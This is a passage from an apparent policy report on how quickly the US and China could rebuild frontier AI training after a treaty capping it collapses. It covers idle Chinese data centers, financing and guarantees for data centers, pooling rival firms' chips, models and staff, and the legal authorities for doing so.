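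Data center building in China became excessive after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The property market had slumped, and local officials wanted another source of growth. Companies, local governments and speculators proposed more than 500 data center projects. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* dates all of them to 2023, while EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* dates them to 2023 and 2024 and reports that more than 150 of the centers were operating. Reuters found in procurement records that state investment in such centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

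By 2025 many of the new centers had few customers. Four people in the industry told Reuters that data centers were using about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). These figures were estimates by insiders and journalists. Reuters also counted canceled data center projects, finding 11 in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

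In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that local officials built too much because they were racing to meet digital development targets, often without checking whether anyone wanted the computing power or whether the local grid could support it. Investors assumed that the government and state-owned companies would become customers. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* reported early on that some operators also lacked the skills to run AI work.

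Many centers also had the wrong equipment. Some had a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips that didn't work well together, and others were out of date before they were fully running. Then DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use, and most of its competitors gave up training their own as a result. Of 144 companies that registered large language models in 2024, only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. The remaining customers mostly wanted to run models, so they preferred data centers close to their users. Many sites in western China missed the program's target of keeping delays to 20 milliseconds or less.

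The NDRC intervened in early 2025, about two years after the boom began. It started a nationwide assessment, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power and would use a minimum share of it.

### Could the idle centers train a frontier model?

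Official figures allow a generous estimate of China's idle computing power. China reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second, roughly the output of 1,000 H100s. China therefore had about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. If three-quarters of that was idle, the idle capacity equaled about 600,000 H100s. The true figure was probably much lower, because the total includes the busy data centers of companies like Alibaba.

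Very little of this could have gone into one frontier training run. Spread evenly over 150 centers, it comes to about 4,000 H100s each, and chips in different cities can't work together as a single cluster. Combining unlike chips within one site is difficult too. But 4,000 H100s would be enough to break the draft treaty described earlier, because at the efficiency assumed in the draft they would pass its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The idle centers would therefore matter more to inspectors than to anyone trying to catch up with the frontier.

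They could still help a rebuild indirectly. Small sites could run existing models for the public, freeing better clusters for training. They could also generate the huge numbers of trial answers that developers use in post-training, since each answer needs only a few chips. Distance from customers made many western centers fail commercially, but it hardly matters for such work or for training.

The buildings may be worth more than the old chips because some already have a substation and a grid connection. An owner would have to replace much of the cooling and wiring, because new AI racks draw tens of kilowatts or more each, compared with several kilowatts for older racks. Replacing this equipment should still be quicker than waiting years for a new connection.

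It is unclear how much of China's computing capacity is still idle. By September 2026 China reported 2,592 EFLOPS, more than three times the mid-2025 total, and its leading AI companies were short of computing power. Even if all the chips that were idle in 2025 were still idle, they would make up less than a quarter of the new total.

### The national computing network

Beijing plans to address the glut by joining the scattered data centers into one national network. A customer would describe a job, and software would send it to a center with suitable spare chips. In June 2025 an adviser to the industry ministry presented plans to connect public computing centers nationwide by 2028, though some analysts doubted the technology would be ready. In April 2026 the network became one of six national infrastructure priorities, which also include water and the power grid.

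The network moves jobs between data centers, but it doesn't combine them into the single large cluster that a frontier training run needs. In a rebuild, the network would be most useful as an inventory. People's Daily reported in June 2026 that a monitoring system at a laboratory in Shenzhen already covered about 72 percent of the country's AI computing and tracked how busy it was. American officials would have to collect that information by survey. It is less clear who would have the authority to reassign the chips. A product manager at China Mobile, a state telecom company, told the newspaper that it was still an open question whether a central scheduler was needed.

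In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a draft NDRC plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on the network over five years, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and the money would come largely from government debt. At least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips, would have to be Chinese, which fits the existing ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers. On July 31 NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi gave a figure of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the network between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)).

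The sums differ mainly because they measure different things. The 2 trillion yuan is a draft spending plan that leaves out what Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies spend on their own. The 4 trillion is a forecast of total investment, which Jiang attributed to unnamed "relevant institutions," according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). The government has published no breakdown, but the smaller sum may well be part of the larger one, with private companies supplying most of the rest. State telecom companies are enterprises too, so Jiang's description doesn't mean that most of the money will be private. Adding the two sums together would be wrong, and so would treating 4 trillion yuan as a state budget. Four trillion yuan is also less than American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

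The NDRC seems wary of repeating the boom. In June it said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). In July Jiang warned against rushing into new computing centers and wanted supply matched to demand (证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026)). These rules make sense in normal times, but if a treaty collapsed, they could slow a rebuild until Beijing relaxed them.

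### What Beijing could speed up

The table gives rough estimates for a site that would match a one-gigawatt American data center. The last column assumes the leadership makes the project a national priority.

| Step | Usual time | With priority from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local approval | Weeks to months | Weeks |
| Buildings and cooling | 10–12 months | 6–9 months |
| Grid connection | 1–2 years, or 3–5 for the largest in crowded areas | Months at a site with spare lines, a year or more elsewhere |
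| New chips | Almost 3 years with a quarter of national supply | 8 months if no other buyer gets any |

The chip estimate comes from the official totals, which rose by 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 410,000 H100s. A one-gigawatt American site full of GB200 chips has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

The eight months in the last column are misleading, because an order from Beijing would only change who gets the chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and everyone else in China would get no new chips for most of a year, and a second site would have to wait. The national supply also includes Nvidia chips, which Washington would presumably stop selling once a treaty collapsed. The supply has been growing quickly, but Schaefer argues that making better chips in China is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. She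 thinks the state can make a difference in infrastructure instead.

If China had to refill its data centers with new chips, getting the chips would probably take longest, unless it was willing to divert them from every other user to one site. Beijing could find land, buildings and electricity for several such sites well before it had enough advanced chips to fill them.

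## Would companies or the federal government lead an American rebuild?

Private companies pay for almost all of America's AI data centers, and the federal government mostly rents computing power from them. A rebuild could work the same way, with Microsoft or Google restarting on its own initiative while the government cleared obstacles. But companies build when they expect to earn the money back, and investors would have good reason to doubt they could after a treaty had banned training for years.

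### What the companies spend and own

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent just over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
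| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's, for example, was outside its cloud business. Still, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will probably reach a trillion dollars. The draft Chinese state plan for a national computing network comes to about $59 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what the four American companies are spending in 2026. That figure excludes spending by private Chinese companies, and data centers cost less to build in China, as The Next Web notes.

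The companies also own most of what a rebuild would need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A new federal project would have no such contracts, so it would have to use rated orders to get ahead of customers that already had them. The companies employ the researchers too, and the government can't draft them under the DPA.

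Companies have a strong commercial motive to restart. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center full of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. A company that returned to training late could also lose customers to a rival with a better model.

### How federal programs compare

The best-known federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, and its main purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI and supercomputers. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it has had trouble getting money. The White House budget for 2027 requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. The money would have come from funds Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects, according to the American Institute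 of Physics. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November would provide about $468 million for the program.

Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. So the government's flagship AI program depends on donations from the companies it would have to lead in a rebuild. Its director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding."

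The four companies spent an average of $2.3 billion a day in the third quarter. The table shows how long they would take to spend various federal sums at that rate.

| Federal money | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for the Genesis Mission | $468 million | 5 hours |
| Most the DPA fund may carry into a new year | $750 million | 8 hours |
| Request for AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | 13 hours |
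| Request for spy agencies' AI chips | $9 billion | 4 days |
| Pentagon's DPA request for 2027, mostly unrelated to AI | $30.4 billion | 13 days |
| Entire Energy Department request for 2027 | $53.9 billion | 24 days |

The last figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* and covers everything the department does, including nuclear weapons.

Congress can spend far more in an emergency than the comparison suggests. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion, which Trump signed two weeks after declaring a national emergency. A treaty collapse might frighten Congress as much as the pandemic did, but the money would still have to go to people who knew how to build and run a large cluster, and few of them work for the government.

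The spy agencies' chip shortage shows how far the government has fallen behind. In May 2026 they couldn't run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies had not budgeted for suitable data centers in earlier years. The White House approved a $9 billion request and moved $800 million from other programs to get some capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have faced a long delay, because classified data centers need stricter security and complete separation from the public internet. The agencies mostly use Amazon's classified cloud, so they would be waiting for a private company to build the capacity.

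### How a treaty would weaken the companies

The hyperscalers would probably survive a treaty like the draft described earlier, because it would let them keep running existing models for customers. If the treaty also restricted chip production, computing power might stay scarce and expensive. But much of today's spending is a bet on better models and fast-growing demand. Without new models, Alphabet would have little reason to buy anything close to $924 billion of equipment and services, and its suppliers would have to find other customers or shrink.

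Companies that mainly develop AI would be in more danger. Anthropic's draft IPO filing shows more than $500 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, according to 董 in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. A treaty could leave such a company owing money for computing power it could no longer use for training. If it went bankrupt or laid off its research staff, the country would lose a team that had trained frontier models together. Some researchers would come back for a rebuild, but after several years many would have other careers, and nobody would have kept up with the banned research.

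Any company that restarted would also have to worry about another treaty. A president could try to reassure investors by promising no new cap, but the next president could negotiate one. A new agreement might even become more likely at the worst point of a crisis, because both governments would want to end it.

### How financing reacted to doubt in autumn 2026

AI companies and their lenders had a milder scare in the autumn of 2026, when investors began to question whether the spending would pay off. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29 after its revenue and earnings missed analysts' forecasts, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after it pays for its investments, was minus $42.4 billion over the previous year. The four companies' combined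 free cash flow fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier, so they have to borrow more of the money for their growth.

On November 5, the Nasdaq 100 share index lost $2.5 trillion in value. Four days later, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks that had been competing to finance AI deals only weeks before now said they would be reluctant to take on more, even when a leading technology company guaranteed the debt. Banks were also demanding higher interest on data center loans, according to The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026).

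Smaller developers felt the change most. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin mining company that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and had to offer 7.875 percent interest. Investors had become wary of construction delays, even with a tenant as safe as Meta. 董 notes that all four high-risk data center bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that. The hyperscalers' borrowing costs rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point relative to government bonds. On the nearly $160 billion of bonds they had sold in 2026, that would add about $400 million a year, which is less than they spend in five hours.

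At the time of 董's article, developers had not had to withdraw any major deal. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, said many companies were racing to get capacity running and cared less about the cost of financing. Amazon's and Alphabet's forecasts of higher spending in 2027 are weaker evidence of the companies' resolve, because they came about a week before the November 5 sell-off.

These investors were worried about profits in a legal, fast-growing business. After a treaty, they would also have to consider whether the business would stay legal. Lenders already plan for a similar risk from export controls. In November, Citi and JPMorgan added terms about American chip restrictions to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). Lenders to a rebuild would probably want a clause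 specifying who pays if a new cap closes the data center. Tenants would want one too. When power was late at a site in New Mexico, Oracle invoked a contract clause on events beyond its control to try to excuse or delay its obligations. A government ban would give a tenant a stronger argument.

### Loan and purchase guarantees

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the fear of a new cap could matter and what the government could do about it. A company builds a new cluster with $10 billion of its own money and $20 billion in loans. After running costs, the cluster would earn $10 billion a year for five years, or $50 billion in total. But there is a 50 percent chance that a new treaty forces it to close after one year. The table shows the combined profit of the company and its lenders in billions of dollars, ignoring interest.

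| | No new cap | New cap after a year | Average profit | Government's bill if there is a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan guarantee | 20 | −10 | 5 | 10 |
| Purchase guarantee | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Without help, the investors on average just get their money back, so they would do better to buy government bonds.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lenders if the company can't. If a cap closes the cluster, the lenders receive the first year's $10 billion from the company and the other $10 billion from the government. The guarantee makes it much easier to borrow, but shareholders still bear a risk because the company would lose its own $10 billion.

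Under a purchase guarantee, the government promises to buy computing time that nobody else wants. Here it agrees to pay $5 billion, half the normal annual income, in each of the four years when the cluster would otherwise earn nothing. The company and its lenders then break even at worst. The contract would have to state that the government owes the money even if the new treaty stops it from using the chips.

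It makes sense for the government to carry this risk, because the government, not the company, decides whether to sign a new treaty. But the guarantees would also make a new treaty more expensive to sign. If ten such clusters had purchase guarantees, signing would cost the government $200 billion.

Under a 1990 law, Congress normally has to set aside the expected loss on a loan guarantee in advance, whether or not anyone later collects on it. In this example that would be $5 billion, so the DPA's legal authority for guarantees would be of little use without a new appropriation.

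Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for AI data centers. She retreated within days, and White House officials indicated that they weren't considering it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't spend scarce public money on such a lucrative industry and should concentrate on removing delays. By their estimate, a year's delay costs the owner of an American data center about 60 percent more than losing typical state tax breaks would. Their argument is convincing for today's industry, but it assumes that investors expect large profits, and a treaty would put that expectation in doubt.

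### The government as first customer

The government could also buy what it needs. If the Pentagon ordered a frontier model for its own use and paid as the work progressed, the developer would have income before any commercial customer returned. Such a contract might be enough to restart one project, but it could hardly support the whole industry, since even the spy agencies' $9 billion equals only four days of private spending. A military customer might also insist on a classified site, which would slow the project.

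Companies might also want protection from lawsuits. The DPA shields them when a rated order makes them late with other deliveries, but not if a hastily trained model helps someone commit a crime. Axios (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to offer liability protection, including exemption from state laws, to companies that worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Such protection would cost the government almost nothing at first and could get a nervous board to approve a training run sooner. It would also remove one of the company's reasons to be careful when it was already in a hurry.

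### OpenAI's proposal for strategic compute

On May 26, 2026, four days after the Times reported the spy agencies' shortage, OpenAI asked Congress to consider a more permanent solution. In a letter to the leaders of both parties, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued that the government needs "strategic compute," a supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that is ready before an emergency. Lehane compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the United States stores in case of a supply crisis, and gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers had been able to run OpenAI's o3 model on Venado because the machine was already there.

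Lehane did not name a sum, a size or a responsible agency, and left Congress and the administration to decide how to provide the computing power. The letter was also about running frontier models for national security, especially cyber defense, not training them. A reserve built to run models might consist of several smaller clusters without the fast connections that a frontier training run needs.

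OpenAI would benefit from such a reserve, because it sells models that the government would run there. The company had already asked for other federal help in an October 2025 letter to the White House, which proposed direct funding to shorten the wait for transformers and other grid equipment, and a reserve of raw materials for AI. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, OpenAI also wanted the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Officials had independently described the shortage to the Times, which supports Lehane's account despite OpenAI's interest.

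The comparison with oil is flawed in practice because oil keeps for decades underground, while stored chips would soon be outdated, since Nvidia usually releases a better one every year. Lehane acknowledged this by asking for compute that the government can refresh, but replacing the chips every few years would make the reserve a permanent expense. The government could use the reserve for research, as the Energy Department does with its supercomputers, and interrupt that work in an emergency.

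In a rebuild, the main advantage of a government-owned reserve cluster would be that the government could start training on it without negotiating with anyone or displacing paying customers. The government would still need a company's researchers and model weights. Under a treaty, China would presumably insist on inspecting the reserve and might demand that it be too small or too slow for training.

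### Who would lead in each case

If the clusters were still in place, the companies could restart largely on their own. The 100,000 or so chips that OpenAI had running in Abilene at the end of 2025 drew a little over 200 MW. At the rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, the chips would earn about $400 million a month. Taking them away from customers for a four-month training run would cost about $1.6 billion in lost revenue, an amount Microsoft invests in a little over three days. Older chips would earn less, so less revenue would be lost, but the run would take longer.

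The companies would mostly need the federal government to make training legal again. Congress would presumably have passed a law to enforce the treaty, and that law could outlast the treaty unless it had an end date or let the president suspend it. Few companies would risk prosecution based only on a presidential speech, so passing a short repeal bill might speed up the rebuild more than federal funding would.

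If the treaty had dispersed the chips, the companies could probably still afford to buy them back. At $3 billion, 100,000 H100s cost less than Alphabet currently spends in a week. The companies would need more help with the sites, and the government could offer federal land and move them up the waiting list for transformers. It could also negotiate with any foreign country holding the chips. Smaller developers and equipment makers would probably need loan guarantees, and even the hyperscalers might want purchase guarantees before they built new data centers that another treaty could close.

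If the treaty had destroyed the chips and the supply chain, the government would have to lead. Rebuilding could take ten years, and even a 5 percent annual chance of a new cap would add up to a 40 percent chance over that decade, before the first new cluster earned any revenue. Few private investors would accept that risk. The government would have to pay for factories in advance or own them itself, as it owned many war plants in the Second World War, and the companies would work as its contractors.

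## Could rival firms' chips, models and staff be pooled into one project?

A government that paid for a rebuild could also pool rival companies' chips, model weights and staff in one project. At least five American companies compete to train the best models, and none has more than a fraction of the country's chips. Extra chips would shorten the training run, which is part of the total time in every case of the rebuild formula. But a merger would also take time, and some of what the companies own is of little use to anyone else.

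### Why different chips don't simply add up

Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) mostly use Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese alternative. Each maker supplies its own programming tools, so a team that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's has to rewrite the code that does most of the arithmetic and then check that training still works.

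Communication between different makers' chips is harder to fix. Chips training one model have to combine their results after every step, using software from their maker. According to *HetCCL* (2026), the makers' communication programs are incompatible, so ordinary training software can run on a cluster of one maker's chips but not on a mixture.

Slower chips also hold back faster ones, because a synchronized step takes as long as its slowest device, as *Poseidon* (2026) notes. If half the chips in a cluster are twice as fast as the rest and all get equal work, the fast ones sit idle half the time and the cluster delivers two-thirds of its nominal computing power. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but they also have to allow for differences in memory and network speed. Even a single company has this problem. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska contains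 four versions of the TPU.

Engineers have trained models on a mix of rival firms' chips, but only on a small scale. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a system that lets the two makers' chips send data directly to each other. On models with seven and eight billion weights, the system reached up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. The result is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger, and AMD's chips and software resemble Nvidia's much more than Google's or Amazon's do.

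### What links between sites allow

Identical chips in different cities still have to exchange data, and one solution is to build a very fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each site would process its share of a batch of data for about five seconds, then exchange proposed changes to the model with the other sites in about a quarter of a second. At worst, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers, but would need permits in many states.

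Some companies already pool chips from separate buildings or sites to train a single model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*. TechInformed reports that Microsoft is linking its largest AI sites, known as Fairwater, by optical cable so that they can train one model together. Still, Epoch AI describes multi-campus clusters as uncommon. Each of these companies was also joining sites that ran its own software, which is much easier than joining Microsoft's sites to Amazon's.

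The other solution is to exchange data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site, or "island," has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps. A coordinator then compares each island's weights with the last shared version and averages the differences:

*average change = (1/M) × the sum over M islands of (old shared weights − island's new weights)*

The coordinator uses this average to update the shared model and sends the result back to the islands. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for islands to wait for one another. If one is late or broken, the others continue. The coordinator gives more weight to islands that have processed more data.

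In a simulation with eight data centers, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can provide.

In another test, half the islands used one version of the TPU and half used another. The slowest islands were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team deliberately made the speeds vary more. The model averaged 55.3 on text tests, compared with 54.4 when every island had to wait for the slowest. Because islands exchange only weights, one island could in principle use Nvidia chips and another TPUs. However, Douillard and colleagues used only Google's chips, and they compared the method with ordinary training only for models of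 up to nine billion weights. Their figures for millions of chips come from simulated failures.

Exchanging data less often can also make training less effective. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which splitting a run among eight islands was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

### Adding up the largest American clusters

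In late November 2026, Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American AI data centers, measured in the number of H100 chips that would do the same work, were:

| Site | Owner | Main chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Nvidia | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | Nvidia | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | Trainium | 818,000 |
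| Prometheus | Meta | Nvidia | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Nvidia | 769,000 |
| **Total** | | | **4,851,000** |

The next table leaves out the Trainium site and then subtracts the losses from distance. It assumes that the chips run at 30 percent of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that is about twice as fast as the standard one.

| | H100 equivalents | Operations in a 100-day run |
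|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 1.5 million | 0.8 × 10²⁸ |
| All five sites, no losses | 4.9 million | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| The four Nvidia sites | 4.0 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| The four, joined by fast fiber (run 5 percent longer) | 3.8 million | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |
| The four, joined by ordinary links (1.5 times less compute) | 2.7 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

Pooling the five sites would therefore provide between 1.8 and 2.6 times as much usable compute as Colossus 2 alone, rather than the 3.3 times found by simple addition. The 1.5 discount is probably too harsh for four sites, though nobody has measured it on a frontier model. The Trainium site could still generate trial answers for post-training.

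A run that took four months on Colossus 2 would take about a month and a half with the fast network, or a little over two months without it. So if preparing to pool took more than about two and a half months, the country would finish sooner by starting at once on one site. The gain could be smaller, because developers can usefully process only so much data in a single step, so at some point extra chips stop speeding up the run.

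### How large could a national project's run be?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a well-funded American national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and 10 to 14 times the pooled runs in the table. They assumed that the project would combine most of the country's chips, by then equal to about 27 million H100s, and use them for 100 days. They thought a project that only consolidated existing chips would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

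The supply of chips has since kept up with this forecast. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of them were in the United States, the American stock would have to grow 2.7-fold in two years to reach 27 million.

Supplying the power looks much harder than Berg and Ho expected. They thought the project would need 7.4 gigawatts and could get it in one place. But the four Nvidia sites above have 3.4 gigawatts for the equivalent of four million H100s, and at that rate 27 million would need about 23 gigawatts. Berg and Ho's figure was low partly because they assumed that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed would draw only 40 percent of their full power. Newer chips will need less power, but the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have only 15.7 gigawatts for computing between them. A run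 on the scale Berg and Ho described would almost certainly have to use many sites, and so would incur the losses described above.

A country rebuilding after a treaty might not need anything so big. If US clusters were intact, Colossus 2 alone could do a training run about 15 times as large as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI considered the largest known run in late 2025. Pooling would matter more if the treaty had scattered the chips so widely that no company had enough for a frontier run. It would also matter more to China, whose clusters are smaller. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

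### Model weights and code

A model is easy to copy but hard to merge with another. The coordinator in DiLoCo can average the islands' weights because the islands all start with copies of one model and their weights never drift far apart. OpenAI's and Google's models have different numbers of layers, divide text into different units and probably store what they have learned in different places, so averaging their weights would be meaningless.

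A company's model weights also depend on its software. To continue training a rival's model, engineers would need the code that defines it, the settings and running averages saved during training, and often the same kind of chip. They might adapt the model in weeks with the original team's help, but could otherwise spend months looking for small errors.

A pooled project would probably choose the best company's model as its base and stop developing the others. The remaining companies could still contribute a lot:

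- Their data, including licensed text, practice problems and human ratings, would work with almost any model.
- Their methods would save experiments. A researcher could explain in an afternoon which expensive ideas had failed.
- Their models could write or grade training examples for the chosen model.

The treaty would make some of these contributions more valuable, since nobody could legally have repeated the experiments while it was in force. But the companies would be giving up the secrets that set them apart, and they would expect to compete again after the emergency.

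### Staff

The project would have to persuade researchers to join. Many would want to help in a crisis, but others might object to military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google didn't renew it. Pay could be another obstacle, because top researchers get much of it as shares in companies that would lose business to the project.

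Security clearances would slow the project if the government made it secret. A top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year, though agencies can grant temporary access sooner. Foreign citizens, who make up a large part of leading AI teams, generally can't get a clearance. The government could limit secrecy to a few military uses and let most staff work under commercial security rules, but then it would lose part of the protection that is meant to justify a national project.

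Even willing people need time to work as one team. Google announced in April 2023 that it was merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and released their first joint model, Gemini, that December. Those eight months included training the model, but the researchers already had the same employer, chips and data centers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic merged, they would have to settle who was in charge and whose software to use.

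Pooling would therefore be fastest if one existing team got all the companies' chips. A few specialists from the other companies could advise that team while their other staff ran existing models for the public. Berg and Ho point out that developers have to run test versions before a much larger run, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than expected. Adding a thousand newcomers wouldn't make those tests finish sooner.

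### Legal routes in the United States

Renting chips is the simplest route, and rivals already do it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, so at least one company already has software for both Nvidia and Trainium chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate revenue of about $2 million a month per megawatt. At that rate, renting the four Nvidia sites for 100 days would cost around $22 billion. The government could pay one company to lead the project and rent the other chips it needs.

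Competitors that wanted to share more than chips would worry about antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets them cooperate under a voluntary agreement. The president or an agency first has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparations for it. Government officials then run the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't achieve the agreement's purpose. A company sued or prosecuted under antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it followed the agreement, unless it acted in order to break that law.

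Companies could rely on this section even if Title I lapsed, but an agreement takes time to set up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on a pandemic agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Officials could prepare an AI agreement while a treaty was still in force. But joining would be voluntary, and the leading company would have the least to gain from sharing its methods.

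The government could try to compel an unwilling company with an allocation order. It would have a stronger case for computing time than for model weights or code. The Act's definition of materials includes the technical information needed to use them. Government lawyers might argue that this covers software, but no court has decided whether it covers a trained model.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, and that an owner who can sue for compensation generally can't get a court to block the taking. A lawful order might therefore take effect at once, with the government paying compensation later, possibly a huge amount. Courts could work out a fair rent for chips from market prices, but they would struggle to value model weights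 and methods, since a secret loses much of its worth once competitors have seen it.

### Legal routes in China

According to Johnson, China's 2025 Intellectual Property Nation-Building Promotion Plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute to national pools of intellectual property and accept centralized arbitration. The pooling rule looks well suited to a joint AI project. The state could declare a training effort a major project and tell Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to take part.

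Pooling would probably help less than it seems. A patent is already public, so pooling it gives other companies permission to use an idea but doesn't teach them how to make it work. The most valuable knowledge in AI is code, data and experience, and a company can hand over its patents while keeping its best engineers busy elsewhere. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so Chinese and American rivals can already build on those models without a government order.

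To pool chips, Beijing could use the national computing network to find spare capacity, and state telecom companies could reserve whole data centers for the project. Officials could also quietly tell private companies to lend their clusters. But engineers would have to make Huawei's and Nvidia's chips work together over long distances, and some of the best Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use are abroad.

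Beijing could choose a lead company and settle arguments between executives faster than Washington could. It might also choose badly, because officials can see which company has the best connections or the most chips more easily than they can judge which team would train the best model.

### The argument over a single national project

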